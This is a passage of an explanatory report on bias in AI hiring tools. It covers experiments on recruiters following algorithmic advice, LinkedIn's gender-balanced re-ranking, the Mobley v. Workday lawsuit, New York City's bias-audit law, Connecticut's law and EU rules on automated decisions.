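Thirteen of the participants took part in interviews and group workshops afterwards. They distinguished between their own biases, their employer's and society's, and saw their job as representing their employer's point of view. None said they were willing to challenge their employer's guidelines. If their employer's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put their employer's interests first.

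The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), concludes that reviewers often go along with an AI's bias when it matches their organisation's norms and objectives. The experiment didn't test this, since participants had no employer to please, so the claim rests on what 13 volunteers said. It is still plausible, because staff at Jobindex described clients who preferred not to hire women with small children, and a recruiter who wanted to satisfy such a client would have little reason to correct a ranking that put these women last.

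The interviewees were happy to let AI analyse data, less happy to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it assess "soft" qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview, which they thought they judged better themselves. Braun and colleagues' callback results suggest that leaving these judgements to people carries a risk, because the racial gaps were largest in jobs where employers had to rely on subjective judgement.

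Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that employers monitor final decisions for bias, examine overrides as well as the software, and give reviewers data on their own record. They also suggest giving reviewers a way to justify overrides, though the extra work could discourage corrections, as it did in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

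### Why the Washington participants followed advice more closely

Professional status probably doesn't explain the difference, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were also professionals and usually followed the more accurate tools. Financial stakes don't explain it either, because the European participants had money to gain by following the advice.

A more likely reason is the information each group had. The Washington participants had to compare full résumés quickly, and the main candidates were about equally good, so the software's unexplained tick or cross could break a tie. The European participants compared only two people on six short facts, and the differences were easy to see. They had also just written down what they valued in an applicant, and the screen showed them exactly where the system's priorities differed from theirs. Someone who thought education mattered more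 than income could see that the grade gave more weight to income, and could discount the grade for that reason.

The two studies differed in too many ways to confirm this explanation. An experiment could test it by giving the same recruiters full résumés for some vacancies and short summaries for others, with the same advice for both.

### Telling applicants that AI will assess them

Recommendations affect only the people who apply, and the use of AI may influence who applies. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) studied this while recruiting a web developer in the United States. They invited 726 people who had expressed interest, about three quarters of them men, to type answers to five interview questions. They told a randomly chosen group that AI would evaluate the answers, and the rest that a hiring team would.

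| | Women who completed the application | Men who completed the application |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring team | 52% | 60% |
| AI | 69% | 48% |

Women submitted 22 per cent of the completed applications in the first group and 29 per cent in the second. The changes in each gender's completion rate were statistically significant, but the change in women's share was not (p = 0.11). In a separate survey of people working in technology, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from a human evaluator than from AI, which may be why more of them completed the application. The reason men dropped out is less clear.

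### Showing evaluators an AI score

In their second experiment, Avery and colleagues asked 507 people who worked in technology, most with experience of hiring decisions, to rate 300 of these applicants. Each evaluator read the answers and background details of two men and two women and rated how well each would do the job on a scale from 0 to 100. The evaluators knew that their ratings would affect which applicants advanced. Some evaluators saw the applicant's first name, some saw the name and the AI's score, and some saw neither.

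Evaluators who saw only the name gave men 74.5 points on average and women 71.6. Hiding the name removed the gap, which is good evidence that the gap came from evaluators knowing the applicant's gender. When evaluators saw both the name and the AI score, men led by 1.1 points, too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

The average gender gap with AI scores was not significantly different from the gap without them (p = 0.22), so the evidence is weaker than Avery and colleagues suggest when they describe the gap as closing. The difference was significant only among the highest ratings, at the 90th percentile, where women gained 6.6 points relative to men (p = 0.02). These ratings matter most for hiring, however, because they determine who makes a shortlist.

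The evaluators didn't simply copy the AI, and only 8 per cent of their ratings were within five points of its score. On average, though, they behaved as if they had combined its score with their own judgement. The AI was much harsher than they were, with an average score of 31, and seeing its scores lowered their average rating from 73 to 56. A weighted average fits these figures:

rating with AI = 0.6 × evaluator's own rating + 0.4 × AI score

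The AI gave women an average score of 32 and men 30. The formula therefore predicts that the evaluators' gap of 2.9 points will shrink to 0.6 × 2.9 − 0.4 × 2, or about 0.9, close to the 1.1 that Avery and colleagues observed. On this reading, the AI score reduced the effect of the evaluators' bias without changing their opinions. If the AI had favoured men by ten points, the same formula would give a gap of 5.7, about twice the evaluators' own.

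The evaluators with the most bias changed the most. Those who believed that men were better at web development rated women 5.6 points lower than men without AI scores, but only 0.6 points lower with them. The researchers had not originally planned this analysis, but its result contrasts with the European experiment, where people's own preferences mattered just as much with advice as without it.

Avery and colleagues then combined the two experiments to estimate who would reach the top of the list. At the 90th percentile of ratings, AI raised women's share by 7.7 percentage points, or 160 per cent, which implies a rise from about 5 per cent to about 12 per cent. They also simulated AI scores with a bias against women. Women ended up worse off than without AI only when that bias reached about 25 per cent, and only for the most selective jobs. The simulation assumes that evaluators wouldn't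 notice the bias and so wouldn't give the scores less weight, and that women would remain as willing to apply.

An employer could have removed the gap in ratings more easily by hiding first names. That would be harder in a live or recorded interview, where evaluators can see or hear the applicant.

### Comparing AI and recruiters on recorded interviews

*A Brave New World of Hiring*, the 2026 study led from Monash University, made that comparison. From April 2024, the researchers advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators, and obtained 1,019 recorded interviews that both a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters had rated. Four recruiters shared the work and watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI read only the transcripts.

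The AI had learned from more than 125,000 earlier interviews, each rated by two or three experts. Its shortlists were quite different from the recruiters', even though a model trained on such imitation labels might be expected to share their preferences.

| | Men | Under-represented minorities (mainly Black and Hispanic) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone interviewed | 59% | 32% |
| Recruiters' shortlist | 63% | 30% |
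| AI's top quarter | 48% | 37% |
| AI's top tenth | 42% | 42% |

The recruiters have only one row because they gave so many tied scores that the cut-offs for their top quarter and top tenth were the same.

On these figures, women's selection rate on the recruiters' shortlist was 0.84 times men's, just above the usual warning level of 0.8. In the AI's top tenth, men's rate was 0.51 times women's. The AI's list would be fairer if the recruiters had underrated women, but otherwise it would introduce a new bias against men. The experts who rated the training interviews may have been fairer than these four recruiters. Using transcripts may also have helped by hiding voices and faces, much as removing names did in the earlier experiment.

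To find out whether the AI's or the recruiters' scores were more informative, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80 per cent of them. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for a recruiter's score. When the researchers used both scores together, the AI's score kept nearly all of its predictive value, while the recruiters' scores lost most of theirs. Among applicants who had been unemployed, the AI's score predicted who found work, but the recruiters' scores did not.

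The AI's scores accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in who got a new job, and the recruiters' scores for less than 1 per cent. Getting a new job also depends on other employers, who may discriminate. The researchers found that the scores were equally predictive for men and women, but this does not show whether the AI's scores for women were too high overall. To find out, they would need to compare the later success of men and women with the same score.

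The recruiters' ratings of the first answer had a correlation above 0.8 with their ratings of the other four, compared with about 0.5 for the AI, which suggests that first impressions carried over. Their scores also drifted and became less predictive as the day went on. But the recruiters never saw the AI's scores, so the study can't show whether seeing them would have improved their decisions.

The study also casts doubt on the earlier finding about who applies. The researchers again told some applicants that AI would assess their interview and others that people would, this time with a much larger sample of about 2,500. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, and the gap was about the same whether they expected AI or people to assess it. Recording spoken answers may put women off in a way that typing does not, or attitudes to AI may have changed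 since the first experiment in 2021 and 2022. Either way, an employer can't rely on AI assessment to attract more women.

### Correcting the order of the list

An employer can also leave the scores alone and change the order in which candidates appear. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn did this in Recruiter, its search tool for employers. LinkedIn aimed for the top of each list to have the same proportions of men and women as the whole set of candidates who matched the search.

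If p is a group's proportion among the matching candidates, the method aims to keep the group's number in the first k places between p × k rounded down and p × k rounded up. It fills the list from the top:

1. If a group would fall below its minimum at the next place, the software adds that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate.
2. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

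Suppose 40 per cent of the matching candidates are women. The table shows an invented list of ten candidates and their scores out of 100.

| Place | Original order | Minimum number of women so far | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 95 | 0 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | Man, 93 | 0 | Man, 93 |
| 3 | Man, 91 | 1 | Woman, 87 |
| 4 | Man, 90 | 1 | Man, 91 |
| 5 | Man, 88 | 2 | Woman, 83 |
| 6 | Woman, 87 | 2 | Man, 90 |
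| 7 | Man, 86 | 2 | Man, 88 |
| 8 | Man, 84 | 3 | Woman, 80 |
| 9 | Woman, 83 | 3 | Man, 86 |
| 10 | Man, 82 | 4 | Woman, 78 |

The first three places must include at least one woman, because 0.4 × 3 is 1.2, which rounds down to 1. The woman who scored 87 therefore moves up from sixth place to third. In the final list, women who scored 80 and 78 replace men who scored 84 and 82. If the scores were accurate, these changes slightly lower the list's quality, but if the scores underrated women by five points, the changes improve it.

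The software corrects any departure from the target, whichever is true. Applied to the Monash study's AI scores, with the interviewees' gender mix as the target, it would have raised men's share of the top tenth from 42 to 59 per cent. The target also depends on who matches the search, so if the search terms exclude qualified women, the re-ranked list will omit them too.

In 2018 LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom, chosen at random, received re-ranked lists. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 per cent. In the top 100 results, the more under-represented gender's typical share rose from about 77 per cent of its target to 99 per cent. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number of positive replies did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the method to all Recruiter users.

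### Whether a balanced list leads to balanced contacts

The published results don't break down the messages by gender, so they don't show whether recruiters contacted more women. The total number of messages would be the same whether recruiters wrote to the women who moved up or skipped them and wrote to men further down the ranking.

The effect of a balanced list depends on how many people the recruiter picks from it. In the example above, a recruiter who contacts all ten people will reach four women instead of two, but one who contacts only five and prefers men can choose five men from either list.

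The other experiments suggest that such preferences would survive. In the European study, the fair system did not weaken the link between people's stated preferences and their choices, and a balanced list gives a recruiter even less reason to reconsider, since it contains no comment on any candidate. But recruiters' choices can also be more balanced than the list, as at Jobindex, where they contacted a higher proportion of women than the software proposed, without any re-ranking. None of these findings comes from a direct test, which would compare the same recruiters' choices from balanced and unbalanced lists.

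The LinkedIn paper covers what the company did in 2018 and 2019, and its ranking may have changed since. Some platforms' lists are not balanced, including those produced by Jobindex's recommender. A company with records like Jobindex's could balance the lists for a random half of its vacancies and count how many men and women its recruiters contacted in each half.

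## Mobley v. Workday: who decides when software scores and an employer chooses

A company that runs a ranking tool can hide or reorder its lists and measure what changes, but a rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection. Derek Mobley says he was rejected more than 100 times by employers that used Workday's software. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. The issue in Mobley v. Workday is whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination when its software scores applicants and an employer makes the choice.

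No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The main rulings so far concern which claims may go ahead, who may join them and what evidence each side must hand over.

### What Mobley says the tools learned

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out Mobley's allegations. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He says every employer he applied to through Workday since 2017 turned him down. One was Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing a very similar job as a contractor. Another, Unum, received his application at 12:55 a.m. and rejected it by 1:50 a.m. He argues that the software could infer his race from his college and his age from his graduation year, 1995.

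The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that bias enters the algorithms through inputs from humans with "built-in motivations, conscious and unconscious, to discriminate". It alleges that the Workday Assessment Connector can detect that an employer disfavours a protected group and then "decrease the rate at which it recommends those candidates". If so, the Connector would be a model trained on imitation labels. The complaint also alleges that pymetrics tests, which learn from an employer's current staff, reproduce the existing workforce.

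Workday denies using pymetrics and says the connector only links employers to other companies' tests. It says a different tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports a match such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Such a tool could work without learning from recruiters' decisions, so the case may not involve reviewer feedback.

The rejections alone are weak evidence of discrimination. Mobley's lawyers estimated that employers using Workday received 266 million applications in 2023 and made 24 million job offers, or about nine offers per 100 applications. If each of his applications had an independent 9 per cent chance of an offer, fewer than one person in 10,000 would fail 100 times in a row. If the chance were 2 per cent, about 13 people in 100 would fail that many times. The applications also weren't independent, because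 a weakness in a résumé can count against it everywhere it is sent.

### Workday's position: employers decide

In a March 2025 brief, Workday compared its recruiting software to Microsoft Word, a product that customers buy and use as they like. Employers can switch the AI features on or off, or ignore their output. A person can still read every application. Some employers read them all, some reject people in batches, and some open only applications from people recommended by someone at the company.

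Workday also has an explanation for rejections in the middle of the night. An employer can set the software to reject anyone who isn't willing to relocate, for example, and to send the email at once. That is a fixed rule and involves no AI. The Unum rejection may therefore show that a machine sent the email, but not that a learned score caused the rejection.

The brief also drew on the plaintiffs' own testimony. Mobley could document or recall only 20 of the jobs and had sometimes left relevant experience off his résumé. Four others who had joined the case admitted applying for jobs whose requirements they didn't meet.

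If an employer reads only the "strong" applications, the score in effect determines who is rejected. Workday's strongest point is that a person can always open the other applications, but its website advertised that its software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

### Why the court let the claim proceed

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), she found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory". Mobley revised the complaint, and in July 2024 she allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed. Such claims require a harmful effect on a group but no intent to discriminate.

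Lin started from the wording of Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination, which define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Courts elsewhere had held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if an employer hands it a job that employers traditionally do themselves. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to advance is such a job, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed it to Workday's software. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same work.

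She distinguished this from the case of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and then discards those over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the employer supplied the rule and the program only carried it out.

Lin also tested Workday's argument by supposing that a vendor deliberately sold a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers using it didn't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be liable for the discrimination.

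Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. Learned bias is hard to challenge with such a claim, because the recruiters whose prejudice shaped the training data may never have seen Mobley's application, and the engineers who trained the model may not have intended to discriminate. A disparate-impact claim avoids this problem because it depends on the tool's effect.

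### From one applicant to more than 15,000

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants were denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation, and the software either sent that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. A "low" match could count as a denial, but the order left open whether a "good" or "fair" match would.

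An applicant didn't need to show that the employer had followed the score, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could still matter later for damages. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this preliminary step as a "low bar".

Mobley's theory about where the bias came from makes a collective case harder. If the software copies each employer's preferences, its bias should differ between employers. Workday argued that the tool would then favour older applicants at an employer with mostly older staff. Lin replied that statistics could show the net effect across employers even if some showed no discrimination. She deferred to a later stage whether any gap came from employers' preferences or from Workday's own algorithms.

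The case has since gained more plaintiffs and claims under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, describes a ruling of 22 June 2026. Judge Lin allowed the California claims because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim by Jill Hughes, another plaintiff, that the tools penalise proxies for illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff hadn't asked permission to add it.

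Workday denied wrongdoing and said its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Even if that is true, the tools could still have learned to penalize applicants through proxies for those traits.

Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page reports that in July 2026 Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have held that applicants can't. A later appeal could therefore end the federal age claim without settling whether the tools are biased.

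Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in the latest major filings, dated 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. It also asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained didn't include it. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to both Bot Mutiny and Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

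### Finding the stage where the gap arises

Suppose 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people aged 40 or over apply to one employer, and 300 in each group are suitable. The software marks some of the suitable applicants "strong". Recruiters read only those applications and interview 90 people. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Biased score, even-handed recruiters | Even-handed score, biased recruiters |
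|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants marked "strong" | 300 | 225 |
| Older applicants marked "strong" | 150 | 225 |
| Younger applicants interviewed | 60 | 60 |
| Older applicants interviewed | 30 | 30 |
| Older-to-younger ratio, scoring | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Older-to-younger ratio, recruiters' choice | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Older-to-younger ratio, whole process | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first case, the recruiters interview 20 per cent of the people they see in each group, so an audit of their choices would find no gap, even though older applicants are half as likely as younger ones to get an interview. In the second case, an audit of the software would find no gap. Applicants couldn't tell the two cases apart, because in both the employer rejects 97 per cent of older applicants and 94 per cent of younger ones.

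Selection rates at each stage are therefore the first thing to examine, but equal rates don't always show that recruiters are unbiased. Older applicants who were rated "strong" despite a biased score might be better qualified than younger applicants with the same rating, just as the women on Jobindex's list may have been better qualified than the men. Recruiters who select both age groups at the same rate could therefore still be biased against older applicants.

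A gap in scores can also reflect real differences between applicants. One test is to rescore the same applications with a different graduation year or college, much as Collier did at St George's. Another is to have recruiters read a random sample of the unread files without seeing the scores. With a biased score, 150 of the 850 unread older applicants would be suitable and none of the 700 younger ones, so a sample of 100 from each group would include about 18 suitable older applicants and no suitable younger ones. With an even-handed score, each sample would include about ten suitable applicants.

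Overrides show what recruiters do when they disagree with the software. If they often advance younger applicants with low scores but seldom do the same for equally suitable older ones, their own choices add to the age gap. If recruiters rarely override the software, they may agree with its scores or may just be deferring to them.

Rejection times help show who decided only when the records also show what happened between application and rejection. If nobody opened the file, no person assessed it, but the cause could be a low score or an employer's fixed rule about relocation. If a recruiter read the file for five minutes, she may have seen the score first. An investigator would need to know which rule or person triggered the rejection and what was on the recruiter's screen.

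According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This supports Workday's point that many rejections through its platform had nothing to do with the AI features, but it is poor evidence that those features are fair. When employers reject nearly everyone, a list of rejections looks much the same with or without bias, and this one includes no younger applicants for comparison. A better test would measure the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on.

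Proof that the score is biased wouldn't show where the bias began. If the model learned from the employer's own recruiters, they could be the source of the bias while appearing even-handed among the candidates they now see. Checking this would require the training labels as well as the scores.

### Who holds the evidence

No single party has all these records. Workday can identify a customer's settings and match scores, but its contracts restrict its access to applicants' data, and it says it has no information on how employers reviewed applications. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no right to obtain that data on demand. When the plaintiffs subpoenaed outside parties, some told them to ask Workday instead.

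Under the same ruling, Workday could keep its bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday can tell the public that it tests its products "rigorously" without giving the plaintiffs the results. But it had to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

The plaintiffs' lawyers may have added to the difficulty. In a January 2026 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) said their conduct raised "serious questions" about whether they could adequately represent the group. A week before a deadline, they had asked for six more months, blaming late or incomplete documents from Workday.

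An applicant can therefore be unable to show who discriminated. In the first case in the table, the employer can say that its recruiters treated both groups alike, and the vendor can say that those recruiters made every choice. Both statements are true, but human review masks the bias in the score, which halved the older applicants' chances.

Employers and vendors can reply that the law already covers this. The 2024 order says that an employer cannot escape liability by delegating hiring, and a disparate-impact claim doesn't require the employer to know how the tool works. The gap in Lin's hypothetical concerned only intentional discrimination. An applicant can sue the employer, which chose the tool and its settings. Workday argues that a supplier shouldn't be held responsible for decisions it neither made nor saw. It also says that whether it acted as an agent depends on how each employer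 used the software for each job.

That reply is sound in principle, but it would leave Mobley with more than 100 separate cases, each about a single rejection. One employer may also have too few applicants to reveal a gap that is clear across hundreds of employers. Suing the vendor lets him combine the evidence, provided the software works similarly for all of them.

The June 2026 ruling makes that route easier under California law. In 2024 Lin dismissed a claim that Workday helped employers to discriminate, partly because Mobley hadn't identified any employer that did. She has now held that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not a customer is liable. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

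### A right to see the score

Two job applicants filed Kistler v. Eightfold in California in January 2026. Eightfold sells software that scores how well applicants match a job. The plaintiffs argue that its reports fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law that lets people see and dispute their credit files. If they are right, applicants would have similar rights over their hiring scores and could use those rights without proving discrimination.

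Such a right would give applicants a record showing that software scored them, which Workday says most members of the age collective lack. They could also correct a wrong date or a missing qualification. But one person's score can't reveal a gap between groups, and it wouldn't show whether the recruiter had looked at it.

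## New York City and European Union rules that depend on human review

Mobley's lawyers have had to fight for data on how Workday's tools treat different groups, but some employers in New York City must publish such data. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023. Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much influence the employer gives its output, so an employer who says that people make the decisions may not need an audit. European Union law also treats human review as a safeguard, but it makes it harder for employers to define their tools as outside its scope.

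### When a score counts under Local Law 144

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The employer must also use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase in its rules. An employer meets the definition if it does any of the following:

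- relies solely on the output and considers nothing else
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law covers screening at any point in the process, not just the final decision. If recruiters open only the applications that score above a cut-off, the employer is relying solely on the score to reject everyone else. On a natural reading, the law covers that tool, however carefully the recruiters choose among the remaining candidates.

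The condition about weight is easier to avoid. Suppose an employer bases 30 per cent of an applicant's total on a software score, 35 per cent on a recruiter's rating and 35 per cent on a rating for experience. The software has the smallest weight, so the employer needs no audit. But if the software's scores run from 20 to 90 while both ratings stay between 70 and 75, the software score can change the total by 21 points and the two ratings together by only 3.5, so the software score will decide most of the order.

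Most recruiters don't write down weights. The evaluators in Avery and colleagues' experiment rated candidates as if they weighted the AI score at 40 per cent and their own opinion at 60 per cent. With those weights, the law would probably not cover the tool, even though it changed the ratings considerably. In the Washington experiment, some people who called the software's advice unimportant had still followed it. An employer can therefore sincerely report that its staff make the decisions while underestimating the software's influence on them.

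The law also doesn't cover tools that search for people who haven't applied. The department's guide exempts software that scans a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because the law protects only candidates for a specific position. A recommender like Jobindex's, which proposes people for recruiters to contact, would need no audit under this exemption.

### What the bias audit calculates

For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates ratios of selection rates, which the rules call impact ratios. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability. So a tool like the one Mobley describes could pass every required calculation and still discriminate against older applicants.

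For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. But few employers interview half their applicants, and a small gap at the median can be much larger near the top. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher.

| | Men | Women | Ratio |
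|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 540 | 460 | 0.85 |
| In the top 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |

The published ratio would be 0.85, above the usual warning level of 0.8. An employer who interviewed only the top 100 would have a ratio well below 0.8.

Local Law 144 does not require an audit to show any particular result. According to the department's guide, it also does not require employers to act on the results, though the ordinary laws against discrimination still apply. In the city's worked example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median compared with 75 per cent of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain much of the gap, but the employer would comply with the law simply by publishing the figures.

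Employers who use the same tool can also share an audit if each contributes its own data. The guide doesn't require them to be hiring for similar jobs. Pooling data this way can hide large gaps in particular positions, as Bommasani and colleagues found in the pymetrics data.

In the minimum audit, the auditor doesn't have to examine what recruiters do with the model's scores or the labels it learned from, even if those labels are biased shortlisting decisions. The selection rate may also count people who move forward after a recruiter has used the tool, in which case the ratio combines the software's effect with the recruiter's.

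### What employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as a jobseeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job pages. The students checked 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

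These numbers can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have an audit it hasn't posted. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can confirm that an employer complied but not that it failed to. When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city.

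The audits that Wright and colleagues found were very favourable. By one count in their paper, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although another figure in it implies about 15. Employers may have withheld worse results. Posting a low ratio gives applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, and a large lawsuit might cost more than the maximum fine for ignoring the law, which they put at $547,500 a year. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

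A later and larger collection of audits looks less favourable. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They obtained 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a single audit may contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53 per cent if just one of them is low.

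Missing information makes even these figures unreliable. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city doesn't let auditors infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate by supposing that every unknown applicant belonged to that group:

lowest possible rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

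highest possible rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

In the city's example of a résumé-screening audit, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants. The ratio of these selection rates was 0.84, but it left out 250 applicants whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all. Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70 per cent of ratios could have been below 0.8 under this kind of extreme assumption. When the researchers instead assumed that unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

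New York City's rules permit test data in a bias audit when an employer has too few records, and 16 per cent of the audit reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit of random scores will tend to find equal treatment whatever the real tool does, but the employer can still post it as a bias audit.

### How the city enforced the law

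The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. The department had found one problem in the posted material of 32 companies. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line, and 75 per cent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

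The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, yet a rejected applicant seldom knows which software an employer used or how much weight the employer gave it. The department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

A demonstration would help show whether recruiters can judge candidates independently of a score, but an inspector would also need records of what they normally do. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement by the department generally, with more money and staff under its new commissioner. Stricter inspection could expose employers who misdescribe their process, but the rules still wouldn't cover a tool that strongly influences decisions but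 falls outside the three conditions.

### Connecticut's bar on blaming the software

Connecticut defines influence more broadly. Its General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers technology whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning that it "meaningfully alters the outcome". A score weighted at 30 per cent could meet that definition even if two other criteria had more weight. Finding out whether it did would require comparing decisions made with and without the score.

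Since 1 October 2026, an employer accused of discrimination in Connecticut can't defend itself by saying it relied on such technology. A court or the state's human rights commission may still consider what the employer did to prevent bias, including how good its tests were, what they found and how it responded. An employer that found a low ratio and did nothing would have a weaker case than one that fixed the tool.

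The provision stops an employer from blaming the software, but it doesn't address an employer who points to a recruiter's approval as proof that the process was fair. The act's separate duties to notify applicants about these tools begin a year later, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

### When a score is itself a decision in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face significant decisions made solely by automated means. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. An employer who relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

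Having a recruiter approve each rejection may not exempt an employer from the rule. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A recruiter who rejects 1,000 applicants below a cut-off with one click hasn't assessed any of them, even though she has the power to change the result.

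The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the decisions, an argument similar to Workday's about employers.

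The court rejected that division and held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all loan applications. If only the lender's final step counted, the applicant might have no way to challenge the scoring, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision to her and the lender wouldn't know how the score worked.

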